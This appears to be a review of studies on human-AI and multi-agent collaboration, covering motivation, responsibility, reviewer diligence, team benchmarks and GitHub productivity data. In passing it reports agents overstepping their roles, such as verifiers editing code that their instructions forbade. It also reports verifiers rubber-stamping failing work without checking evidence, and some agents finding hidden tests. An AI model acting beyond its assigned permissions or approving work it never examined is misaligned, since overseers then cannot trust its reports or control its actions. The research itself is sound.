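Most people do some of their work without AI, so its effect on that work also matters. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people on professional writing and brainstorming tasks. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided.

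AI improved performance on the first task, but the gain did not carry over to the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone reported more boredom and less intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake), but they also felt more in control. Feeling bored does not necessarily mean they performed worse.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured behavior instead in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three randomized trials, some participants had GPT-5's help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it without warning. The table shows how participants did on the last three problems, when no one had help.

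| Trial | Participants analyzed | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect, because weak participants could pass its entry requirement with the AI's help but not without it. The second trial corrected for this with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank. All three differences in solved problems are statistically significant, but the difference in skipping is not significant in the second trial.

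Skipping is a better measure of effort than scores, because people who had let the AI solve their fractions had also practiced less, which could lower their scores even if they tried just as hard. In the second trial, those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have already differed.

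Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of their answers and tested them immediately after removing the AI. The trials therefore show a short-term drop in persistence when little is at stake. It is unknown whether the drop lasts until the next morning or occurs in a job that people care about.

### Feeling responsible for a shared mistake

In four experiments with about 1,800 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people assign more responsibility to a human whose teammate is an AI than to one whose teammate is another person. The opposite result would have helped explain loafing. In the first experiment, participants imagined processing bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then read that an audit had held their team responsible for discriminating against applicants. They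 rated their own responsibility, from 0 to 100, at 47.81 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human one. In the other three experiments, which covered both people's own responsibility and that of an imagined employee, the difference was between 9 and 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it partly to a belief that the AI has less freedom to decide what it does.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021), 102 people solved a task with a virtual assistant and tended to cede responsibility to it. They actually worked with the assistant, whereas the bank employees were imaginary, but the assistant was far more limited than current AI.

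Even if people feel more responsible alongside AI, they won't necessarily check more carefully. Participants in the bank experiments judged responsibility after learning of an error, while a reviewer has to decide how carefully to look before knowing whether there is one. A reviewer who is confident that the agent is right doesn't expect to have to answer for an error. The scales also divided responsibility between two partners, so if people think an AI can't carry much of it, the human's share rises even if the human feels no stronger duty.

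Conscientious people can also miss things. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups said they felt responsible and had tried hard, yet the people who inspected boards after the robot missed more defects. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how responsible they feel before a review and then counting the errors they find.

### Identifying reviewers, planting errors and judging first

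The standard remedy for loafing is to make each person's contribution identifiable. The first inspectors in Cymek's study took longer than people working alone when they knew someone would see their marks, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072), and they did not find significantly more targets. When a person reviews an agent's work, a log shows who approved it but not whether that person understood it. Naming the reviewer may discourage deliberate shortcuts, but it does little to help a reviewer who looks at the work and fails to notice a problem.

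The evidence that changing how an AI appears on screen reduces loafing is even weaker. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three layouts for discussions between two people and an AI. It reports less loafing in one layout, but only for one of the two people and based on that person's self-report.

Planting errors deals with attention more directly. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. A company could do the same with an agent's output, and could then also measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which is the quantity d in the calculation of whether review is worthwhile. The estimate is rough unless the company plants many errors. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. Planted errors also have to resemble those the agent really makes,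 and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss. Cymek recommends fake targets to improve detection but did not test them.

The third remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the AI's answer. This keeps the two judgments independent. In the chemical plant, people loafed only when they could see a colleague's verdicts. But the gain for the pair may be small. In the last quarter of Cymek's pictures, pairs found 70% of targets when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and 67% in the experiment where marks were visible. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who got the AI's opinion first.

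People may also resist making their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less favorably than easier designs. Judging first also means doing the work twice, which is acceptable when reading a mammogram but defeats the purpose of giving an agent a day's programming. For long tasks, a reviewer can judge a small part independently before opening the agent's work, for example by estimating a report's main figure or writing down how the software should behave in a few difficult cases.

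## Simulated teams and benchmarks: when more collaborators lower the score

People remember a task they have done, so experiments with people compare different people, or the same people on different tasks, and need many participants to average out individual differences. With a language model, a researcher can run a task, clear the model's memory and run it again with one more member on the team. The task, tools and model stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the change in the team or from chance, and repeated runs reduce the role of chance.

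Agents also don't loaf in the usual sense, so a team of agents suffers mostly coordination losses. The drawback of simulation is that a simulated person has only the model's knowledge to draw on and never gets tired, bored or annoyed.

### An agent with simulated colleagues

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 38 archaeology questions to an AI agent working alone or with one or two simulated humans. Each team received tables of data and a question, such as in which century copper first peaked, and had to submit an answer backed by evidence. The simulated "data analyst" had instructions to focus on choosing variables and checking calculations, and the "researcher" on the wording of the question and the strength of the evidence. All team members shared a workspace, could send messages or act at any time, and ran on the same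 model, DeepSeek V3.2.

Some teams had no further structure. Others began by writing a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. They also chose which actions would require approval and who would decide on each one. The experiment ran 13 versions of the team on 38 tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,482 sessions. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

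| Team | Score without structure | Score with record and gates | Messages without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 | 3.5 / 11 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 | 3.5 / 12 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 | 6.1 / 18 |

Without structure, each added teammate lowered the average score, and the team of three did worst. The record and gates raised that team's score by 0.13 but tripled its messages. Its other actions rose only from 7.6 to 7.9 per session.

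These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. Each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. If the averages were independent, the drop from 0.71 to 0.63 would have a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the drop. The gain of 0.13 would be about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. The structured trio's lead of 0.05 over the lone agent is smaller than its standard error of 0.07, so there is no good evidence of synergy. All the teams did the same 38 tasks, so comparing them task by task would have been more precise, but Kotalwar and colleagues report only averages.

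The record and the gates seem to work best together. The team of three scored 0.69 with the record alone and 0.64 with gates that the researchers had assigned in advance. A plausible reason is that members can see from the record whose opinion matters but don't have to wait for it unless there is a gate, and a gate alone may put the wrong member in charge. The same caution about standard errors applies to these scores.

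### How a useful objection got lost

Kotalwar and colleagues traced one failure on the copper question. The copper measure jumps from −0.50 in 3600 BCE to 0.69 in 3500 BCE, and the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. The agent smoothed the data before looking for peaks, which led it to a much later peak. The simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer matched the question. The agent could edit the answer without addressing these requests, and the team submitted the 9th century BCE.

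In a structured run of the same task, the analyst checked what counted as a peak before the agent compared the candidates. The agent then redid the calculation before editing the answer. The analyst had the same instructions and model in both runs, but in the structured run the team acted on the analyst's objection in time. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a mechanism, so it can't show how common such failures are.

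A second model judged how well the evidence in each session supported the final answer. The lone agent averaged 0.28 on this measure, the unstructured teams 0.18 or 0.19, and the structured trio 0.23. Although the trio's answers scored higher, they were not better supported than the lone agent's.

The design also limits how much the extra members could contribute. The "researcher" was the agent's own model with different instructions, so it could direct attention to a neglected question but could hardly supply a fact that the agent lacked. Adding it required all the usual coordination but raised the team's potential productivity very little. The experiment is therefore better evidence about losses from coordination than about the value of a real archaeologist.

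### Initiative entropy

To measure how evenly members shared the lead, Kotalwar and colleagues used initiative entropy. A model picks out the moments in a session when someone takes the initiative, and *p* is each member's share of them. For a team of *n* members,

initiative entropy = −Σ p log p / log n.

The result is 0 if one member takes every initiative and 1 if all take equally many. In a trio, shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.58, and shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.86. The unstructured trio averaged 0.54 and the structured one 0.85, so the record and gates appear to have reduced one member's dominance and spread initiative more evenly.

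A team can score lower when the split is more even. When the agent and the researcher had the shared record but no gates, their entropy rose from 0.37 to 0.69 and their score fell from 0.68 to 0.64. Preassigned gates lowered entropy for the agent and the data analyst from 0.31 to 0.25 and raised their score from 0.69 to 0.74. If one member is much better at a task than the others, the team may do best when that member leads throughout.

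### Roles that members cannot swap

In the archaeology teams, the agent could do every part of the job by itself. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made that impossible by splitting programming and data tasks among three agents with different access rights, which the operating system enforced. A planner could read the full requirements but not change any files. An executor could write and run code but saw only a short brief and whatever the planner told it. A verifier approved or rejected the work. It could read the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, but could not run anything.

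The restrictions matter because agents tend to ignore roles that exist only in their instructions. In a separate comparison on 25 tasks, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only their instructions forbade it and 72 times when the system blocked them. Yet the teams passed about as many tasks either way, 42.7% with instructions alone and 40.5% with enforcement. The pass rates alone would not have shown that verifiers were often doing the executor's job.

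Information got lost between the planner and the executor. On 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but the executor's commands and their results contained only 24%. The executor may have followed some instructions without repeating their words, so the true loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Kim and colleagues summarize how well a team overcomes the split with the Teamwork Necessity Index:

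index = (team − restricted agent) / (full-access agent − restricted agent)

The restricted agent works alone with the executor's limited access, and the full-access agent works alone with access to everything. If they score 0.50 and 0.80 and the team scores 0.65, the index is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, so the team recovered half of what the lone agent lost when it couldn't see the requirements. An index above 1 means the team beat the full-access agent. To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, the researchers raise any denominator below 0.05 to 0.05, and they leave those tasks out of their summaries.

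A high index therefore doesn't mean that a company should form a team, because much of the team's work compensates for a handicap that the benchmark created. If the company can show the executor the requirements, it should usually do that first. The index is more relevant when the information is hard to hand over, for example because an employee knows a customer's preferences but has never written them down.

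### When the lone agent is a poor comparison

In tests on 90 tasks, giving a lone agent more information often did not improve its performance, contrary to another assumption behind the index. The figures below are the percentages of tasks passed.

| Model | Alone, full requirements | Alone, brief only | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
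| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 20 percentage points more tasks than a lone agent with the full requirements, but a lone Sonnet agent that saw only the brief did just as well as the team. GPT-5.4 did better alone with the brief than in a team. The 20-point gap is therefore not strong evidence for teamwork. Something about the full-requirements condition, perhaps the length of the requirements, evidently lowered these models' scores, and a lone agent could avoid the problem by working from the brief.

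Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the comparison, scored about the same in all three conditions. Its team led by 2.2 points, or two tasks out of 90, which is well within the range of chance.

### Do teams really help on hard tasks?

Kim and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison on 155 tasks, with Gemini-3 Flash in every role. They scored each submission by the share of checks it passed rather than as a simple pass or fail. The average team scored 0.5 points higher than the lone agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then divided the tasks into fifths by the lone agent's score. On the 31 tasks in the lowest fifth, teams scored 15.7 points higher than the lone agent, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 25.7. They scored 8.8 points higher in the next fifth and between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower in each of the top three.

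This fits the idea that help is most useful to someone who is stuck, but regression to the mean would also produce it. Suppose a team and a lone agent are equally good and average 50 on every task, but luck moves each result up or down by 20 points. The team still averages 50 on the tasks where the agent happened to score 30, so it seems to gain 20 points there, and it seems to lose 20 on the tasks where the agent scored 70. Teamwork has no effect in this example, but the pattern appears because the same solo score both sorts the tasks and serves as the baseline.

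Luck affects scores in this benchmark. In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues ran each combination of team and task with three random seeds, and 28.9% of the combinations passed on some seeds and failed on others. Suppose the lone agent averaged 55 points overall and 10 on the fifth of tasks where it scored lowest. If luck accounts for a share w of the variation in solo scores, an equally good team would seem to gain w × (55 − 10) points on those tasks. A share of 35% would explain the entire 15.7-point gain on the hardest tasks.

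Luck alone fits the rest of the pattern less well, because it would make the losses grow steadily with the solo score and leave almost none in the middle fifth, where teams lost at least 6.8 points. So teams probably do harm some work that a lone agent would have done well, but how much they help on hard tasks is uncertain.

The paper's check on one rival explanation has the same weakness. If teams helped by passing on the requirements, they should gain most where hiding the requirements hurt the lone agent most. The researchers found the opposite, a correlation of −0.45, and concluded that passing on requirements doesn't explain the pattern. But a lucky solo run makes hiding the requirements look more harmful and the team look less helpful, and this alone pushes the correlation below zero. In a further analysis of several models, the fitted benefit peaked where the lone agent scored 0.54,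 in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom.

Running the lone agent twice on each task would largely settle the question. Researchers could use the first run to sort the tasks and the second as the baseline, so luck in the first run would no longer affect the comparison.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

Adding a planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, but adding a verifier lowered it by 5.5. A verifier that wrongly approves bad work leaves the team no worse off than it would be without one, apart from the cost of running it. Verifiers must therefore sometimes have spoiled work that was already good, and Kim and colleagues suggest that they redirected or overwrote it.

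The researchers measured how often verifiers were wrong by trying all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles. Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests and rejected 6.6% of those that passed. The share of failing submissions they approved ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. The finding that teams do better without a verifier comes from the 155-task comparison, in which Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient of the three, filled every role.

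The 49.4% figure covers only runs in which the verifier reached a verdict. In 942 of 2,025 runs it didn't, because of errors, time limits or unfinished turns. Counting those runs as not approved lowers the share to 22.3%, which is the relevant figure for a company that blocks all work without explicit approval. The 49.4% figure indicates how much to trust the approval process when the verifier reaches a verdict. It implies that verifiers caught only about half of the failures, and this share is the quantity d in the earlier condition for when review is worthwhile.

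In many of the wrong approvals, the verifier either approved the work without opening the evidence or repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. This looks like loafing, but these verifiers had no effort to save, so quick approval alone doesn't prove that people are loafing either.

### The same roles with people

Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot of 40 sessions with 18 people, covering 21 tasks. Some people worked alone, some formed teams of three, and others acted as the verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor.

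| | One person | One person, two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median minutes | 11 | 3 | 26 |
| Median actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions approved as complete | – | 16 | 11 |
| Sessions passing every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks passed | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

People paired with agents typically spent three minutes and took two actions before they finished, and 16 of the 17 approved the work. The 15-point gap between this 94% approval rate and the average score of 0.79 doesn't measure how much people overrated the work, because the approval rate is a share of sessions and the score is an average share of checks passed. If every submission had passed exactly 79% of its checks, for example, none would have been complete and all 16 approvals would have been wrong.

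The right comparison is with the four sessions that passed every check. At least 12 of the 16 approved submissions failed one or more checks. That count may overstate the problem, because the researchers graded the work afterwards and couldn't fully reproduce one automated test, so some submissions counted as failures may have been complete.

In the pilot, people with agents spent about a quarter as long as people working alone and passed almost the same average share of checks. The three-person teams used about 78 person-minutes and did worse. These differences may reflect the tasks, because participants picked their own and the groups worked on largely different ones. The pilot also has no result for the agents alone on the same tasks, so it can't show whether the three-minute check improved anything.

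The small sample leaves the exact figures very uncertain. More than half of the sessions with agents also lasted less than five minutes, the study's own minimum for comparing outcomes. The pilot does suggest that a fast approval is easy to get when a participant has little at stake. Among the three-person teams, members blamed time pressure in 17 of 32 survey responses and information missing between roles in 14. They chose missed verification only four times, although their verifiers had approved every submission and no submission passed all the checks.

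### How overhead depends on the structure and the task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of agent teams, covering 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task. The researchers tested a single agent and four kinds of team, in which agents worked independently, debated with each other, worked under a coordinator, or combined a coordinator with debate. Each team received the same total computing budget as the single agent, so every message between agents left less for the task.

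A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, and independent agents needed 11.4, or 58% more. Teams that debated needed 26.1, teams with a coordinator needed 27.7, and the mixture needed 44.3, which is 515% more than a single agent. Two teams of three could therefore differ more than twofold in overhead, depending on how their members were allowed to communicate.

The researchers also fitted a curve for how turns grow with the number of agents n:

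turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

On this curve, doubling the team from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, from about 24 to about 69, while the number of pairs grows fivefold, from three to 15. The curve is based on averages from a few team structures, so its predictions for larger teams are rough.

Whether the overhead was worthwhile depended mainly on the task. The next table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change for the worst and best team structures.

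| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Across all of these, the average change was −0.3%, but that average hides differences between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can look through the news, another can search regulatory filings and a third can study a company's operations before a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although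 the third could have done everything.

The fixed budget probably makes teams look worse than they would in a company that can buy more computing. Parallel work can also finish sooner, which success rates don't measure. But a company that pays for six times as many turns should compare the team's results with what a single agent could have done for the same money.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and they describe this as their most robust result. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The decline in benefit is no longer clearly significant once they account for the data covering only six kinds of task. Success is still significantly higher where a single agent also does well, but that doesn't establish a threshold. Single agents succeeded less than 45% of the time on both web research and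 command-line tasks, yet even the best teams gained little on them. How well a task divides seems a safer guide to whether a team will help.

### Two coding agents with overlapping work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a common situation in software development. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. They worked in separate copies and could exchange messages but not see each other's files. The researchers then combined the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. As a baseline, one agent implemented both features alone.

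On the 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent with the same workload. The lone agent also had to pass the tests for both features, so that requirement can't explain the gap. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, perhaps because agents had attention to spare for coordination on easy tasks and would have failed the hard ones anyway.

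A smaller test used 46 tasks and two to four agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent added its own feature, some decline would be expected even if coordination became no harder, because more parts had to work. A 68.6% success rate for two equal and independent parts implies 82.8% for each, so three such parts would all succeed 56.8% of the time and four 47.1%. By this estimate, the added parts account for more than half of the decline, and additional trouble combining them accounts for the rest. The tasks were also unusually easy for pairs, which succeeded on them far more often than on the full benchmark.

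Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages made conflicting edits to the same lines less likely but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on where each would work but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the line numbers correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

The timing and content of messages seemed to matter. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, though agents that plan early may also be better in other ways. The researchers read 50 failed sessions and attributed 42% of them to an agent disregarding what its partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

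The agents worked in separate copies of the code, which made coordination harder than it needs to be. An agent that was told "I have added the function" couldn't open the file to check. Real development teams can look at each other's changes and test a combined version before they finish. The result applies best to people or agents who work apart for a long time and combine everything at the end.

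### Surplus members

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave agents a shared workspace and recorded every message and every file the agents read or wrote with their tools. The study covers 1,902 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the researchers split the description of a small program into four parts and divided these among the agents, which had to put the whole together.

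A team of eight therefore had four agents with no information to contribute. These four sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each, compared with 8.4 for agents that held part of the information. They had to ask the others for everything. In one set of runs with no conflicting instructions, teams exchanged an average of 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Teams of each size succeeded in all ten runs.

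Measured by success, these teams had no process loss, but the largest sent more than ten times as many messages as the smallest without achieving anything more. The task was too easy to show whether the extra communication would also have caused mistakes, and agents in some runs found the hidden tests, which may have made success look even easier.

On a longer task with 16 steps, the number of messages rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then stayed at 46.8 with 16. Each agent in the largest team had one step, so a lack of work can't explain the plateau. The agents had switched from addressing individuals to addressing everyone.

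The amount each agent had to read still rose. Teams of eight sent about 35 messages to individuals and 12 to everyone, while teams of 16 sent about 12 and 34. If every agent read every message it received, the average agent read 15 messages in a team of eight and 33 in a team of 16. Counting only the messages sent would not show this increase, and the extra reading would take a lot of time if some of the readers were people.

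Agents can produce fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, by writing information down once. Requiring eight agents to coordinate through shared files on the four-part task cut token output by about 42%. On a task where agents passed work along a chain, the same rule raised output by about 10%, because they were already using files. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator brought no reliable improvement, since it didn't change who talked to whom.

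### The rounding error that nobody owned

Adding agents did cause failures in a calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten. Every failure occurred between the seventh step, which calculated tax, and the eighth, which prepared invoices. The instructions for the seventh step were to pass the tax on without rounding, and those for the eighth were to round once at the end. A single agent had both instructions in the smaller teams, but in the teams of eight they were split between two agents.

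The teams discussed rounding in all ten runs and still didn't settle it, even though they exchanged more messages than the teams of four. This suggests that more discussion won't help unless someone is responsible for deciding how two parts fit together. When the work allows it, assigning adjacent steps to the same member is even simpler.

Destefanis and Aste also found that teams with identical instructions could behave very differently. In the most extreme case, one set of ten runs averaged 31.4 messages, while another set with the same configuration averaged 2.0. Teams behaved much more consistently on the chain tasks. A company that counts messages in a single trial of an agent team may therefore learn little about what the next run will cost.

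### Is there a best team size?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from one to 32 on eight web development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 400,000 in total, the average per agent halves while the total quadruples. They didn't measure software quality or completion time when they varied team size, so the results can't show that eight agents were better than one.

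Extra agents can also duplicate each other's work. In *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (Ackölf and Sparks, 2026), teams of five agents chose groups of materials to examine. Only 5% to 10% of their choices were distinct, and the teams did worse than random search. The agents ran on a very small model, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

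These experiments do not identify a single best team size. A second agent can help when there is a second stream of work, as in the financial analysis, but a fifth agent mostly adds questions when the work has only four parts.

### What carries over to people

Failures caused by how a team divides its work are the most likely to occur with people too. Suppose an employee knows that a customer wants prices rounded only on the final invoice, and an agent writes the code that calculates tax. They face the same problem as the seventh and eighth agents, no matter how motivated the employee is. An objection can also come too late to affect a report, whether a model or a person raises it. Researchers can find such weak points easily with a benchmark because they can move a boundary between two roles and run everything again.

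The size of the losses in simulated teams doesn't carry over to teams with real people, because messages between people take working time, while those between agents use only computing. The structured archaeology trio exchanged 18 messages per session. If two real people each spent a minute reading or writing every message, they would together spend 36 minutes to gain a lead of 0.05 over the agent alone, which may be due to chance. A real analyst might also ignore half the messages or take a day to answer.

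Simulations leave out the main reason for including a person, which is that the person has knowledge or skills the agent lacks. A real archaeologist might recognize that a peak in the copper data came from a change in excavation methods, but a copy of the agent is unlikely to know this if the agent doesn't. The simulated trio's lower score therefore can't show that adding two human experts would make the result worse.

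People also learn, lose interest and worry about blame, so after a month they may click quickly through an approval step that worked with a simulated approver. Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated collaborators reproduced important patterns of human behavior, but say that their results need testing with real users. Simulation can sensibly be used to narrow down which teams to test on people. Testing all 13 of their team versions would take a large experiment, but comparing the agent alone with the best and worst versions would need only three conditions.

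Newer models could change the results in either direction. The pairs in CooperBench used models from 2025, and even the newest models tested in any of these studies, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are behind the strongest available at the end of 2026. A better agent may keep its promises and answer questions more reliably, which would lower coordination loss, but it also raises the solo baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same alone and in a team, which is consistent with both effects. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 often succeeded in the shared workspace, but their tasks were small and they could see each other's files, so the contrast with CooperBench doesn't show that newer models coordinate better. Showing that would require running old and new models on the same tasks, both alone and in teams.

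## Field data: how much faster coding becomes finished software

A benchmark ends when the code passes its tests, but in a company somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and get it to users. Software is a good place to look for losses at these later stages because each stage leaves a dated record. Developers save their work in commits, each a set of related changes with a short description. When the work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time they publish a release, a numbered version that people can install.

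### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used these records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for software projects, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Supervised agents, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

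Developers chose when to adopt a tool, so Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with someone who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. The table shows the percentage increase in adopters' weekly output, relative to their matches, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

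| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

"Projects" means the number of different projects a developer contributed to. Together, the three generations of tools raised commits by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The total for releases excludes autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. If they are excluded from commits too, commits rose by about 145%, which is still far more than releases. The totals also add up effects on different groups of people, since the early adopters of autocomplete were not necessarily the people who took up agents in 2025.

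Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with the weak-link formula. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, which affects only the writing of code, and got an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage. With these values, a 228% increase in lines of code should raise files by 54% (the measured increase was 51%), commits by 30% (36%), pull requests by 19% (11%), projects by 13% (14%) and releases by 9% (10%).

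The fit is good, but the low elasticity depends heavily on the first step, from lines of code to files. If the calculation starts from files, an elasticity of 1 with a weight of 0.65 fits the other four figures about as well, predicting increases of 31%, 19%, 12% and 8%. Of the two elasticities, only 0.25 puts a ceiling on what additional code can achieve. Lines of code are also the least reliable of the counts, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion, but people may well accept a suggestion longer than what they would have typed.

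Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, infers a higher elasticity from figures published by Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the elasticity between coding and other research work were 0.3, contributors would have to be coding 114 times as fast as before and spending only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more. If coding used to take half of the working day, the same model implies that eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. These estimates also rely on lines of code, and they assume that people divide their time in the most productive way.

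The gain from agents seems to shrink less when they work on later stages. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. The drop in gains between code and releases may therefore get smaller as agents take over more of the process.

### Other explanations for the drop

AI does not seem to have led developers to split the same work into smaller commits, which would raise the number of commits without any more work being done. With supervised agents, lines of code rose to about 8.4 times their earlier level and commits to 2.1 times, which suggests roughly four times as many lines per commit. Wordier code could explain some of this increase. Kwa estimates from a trial in early 2025 that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Unless agents' code has become much wordier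 since then, the average commit contains at least as much work as before.

The figures for commits and releases also cover different groups of developers. To calculate a percentage increase in releases, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had published at least one release shortly before adopting the tool, and only about one in eight agent adopters had. These developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from supervised agents. Commits rose by 62% among the most active quarter of developers and by 217% among the least active quarter. This difference between the groups could explain part of the drop from 109% for commits to 20% for releases. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gains shrink from stage to stage at different levels of activity, and even the 62% increase in commits among the most active quarter is about three times the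 20% increase in releases.

Some of the missing releases may be late, because the effect on releases builds up slowly after adoption and the comparison ends after 30 weeks. A count of releases also ignores their size. A project that publishes a new version every month will have 12 releases a year even if each one contains twice as many improvements as before.

The estimated gains may be too high, since people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer. Adopters of both made many more commits at first, but the effect soon faded, disappearing for the subscription and settling at 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

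*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomized trials of an autocomplete tool at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so the 36% increase in commits on GitHub is plausible. The trials cannot confirm the much larger figures for agents. However, a busy period would tend to inflate every stage, so selection explains large gains better than it explains why they shrink on the way to a release.

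Another possibility is that AI helps people start projects that few others want. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new Android apps and browser extensions from Google's stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

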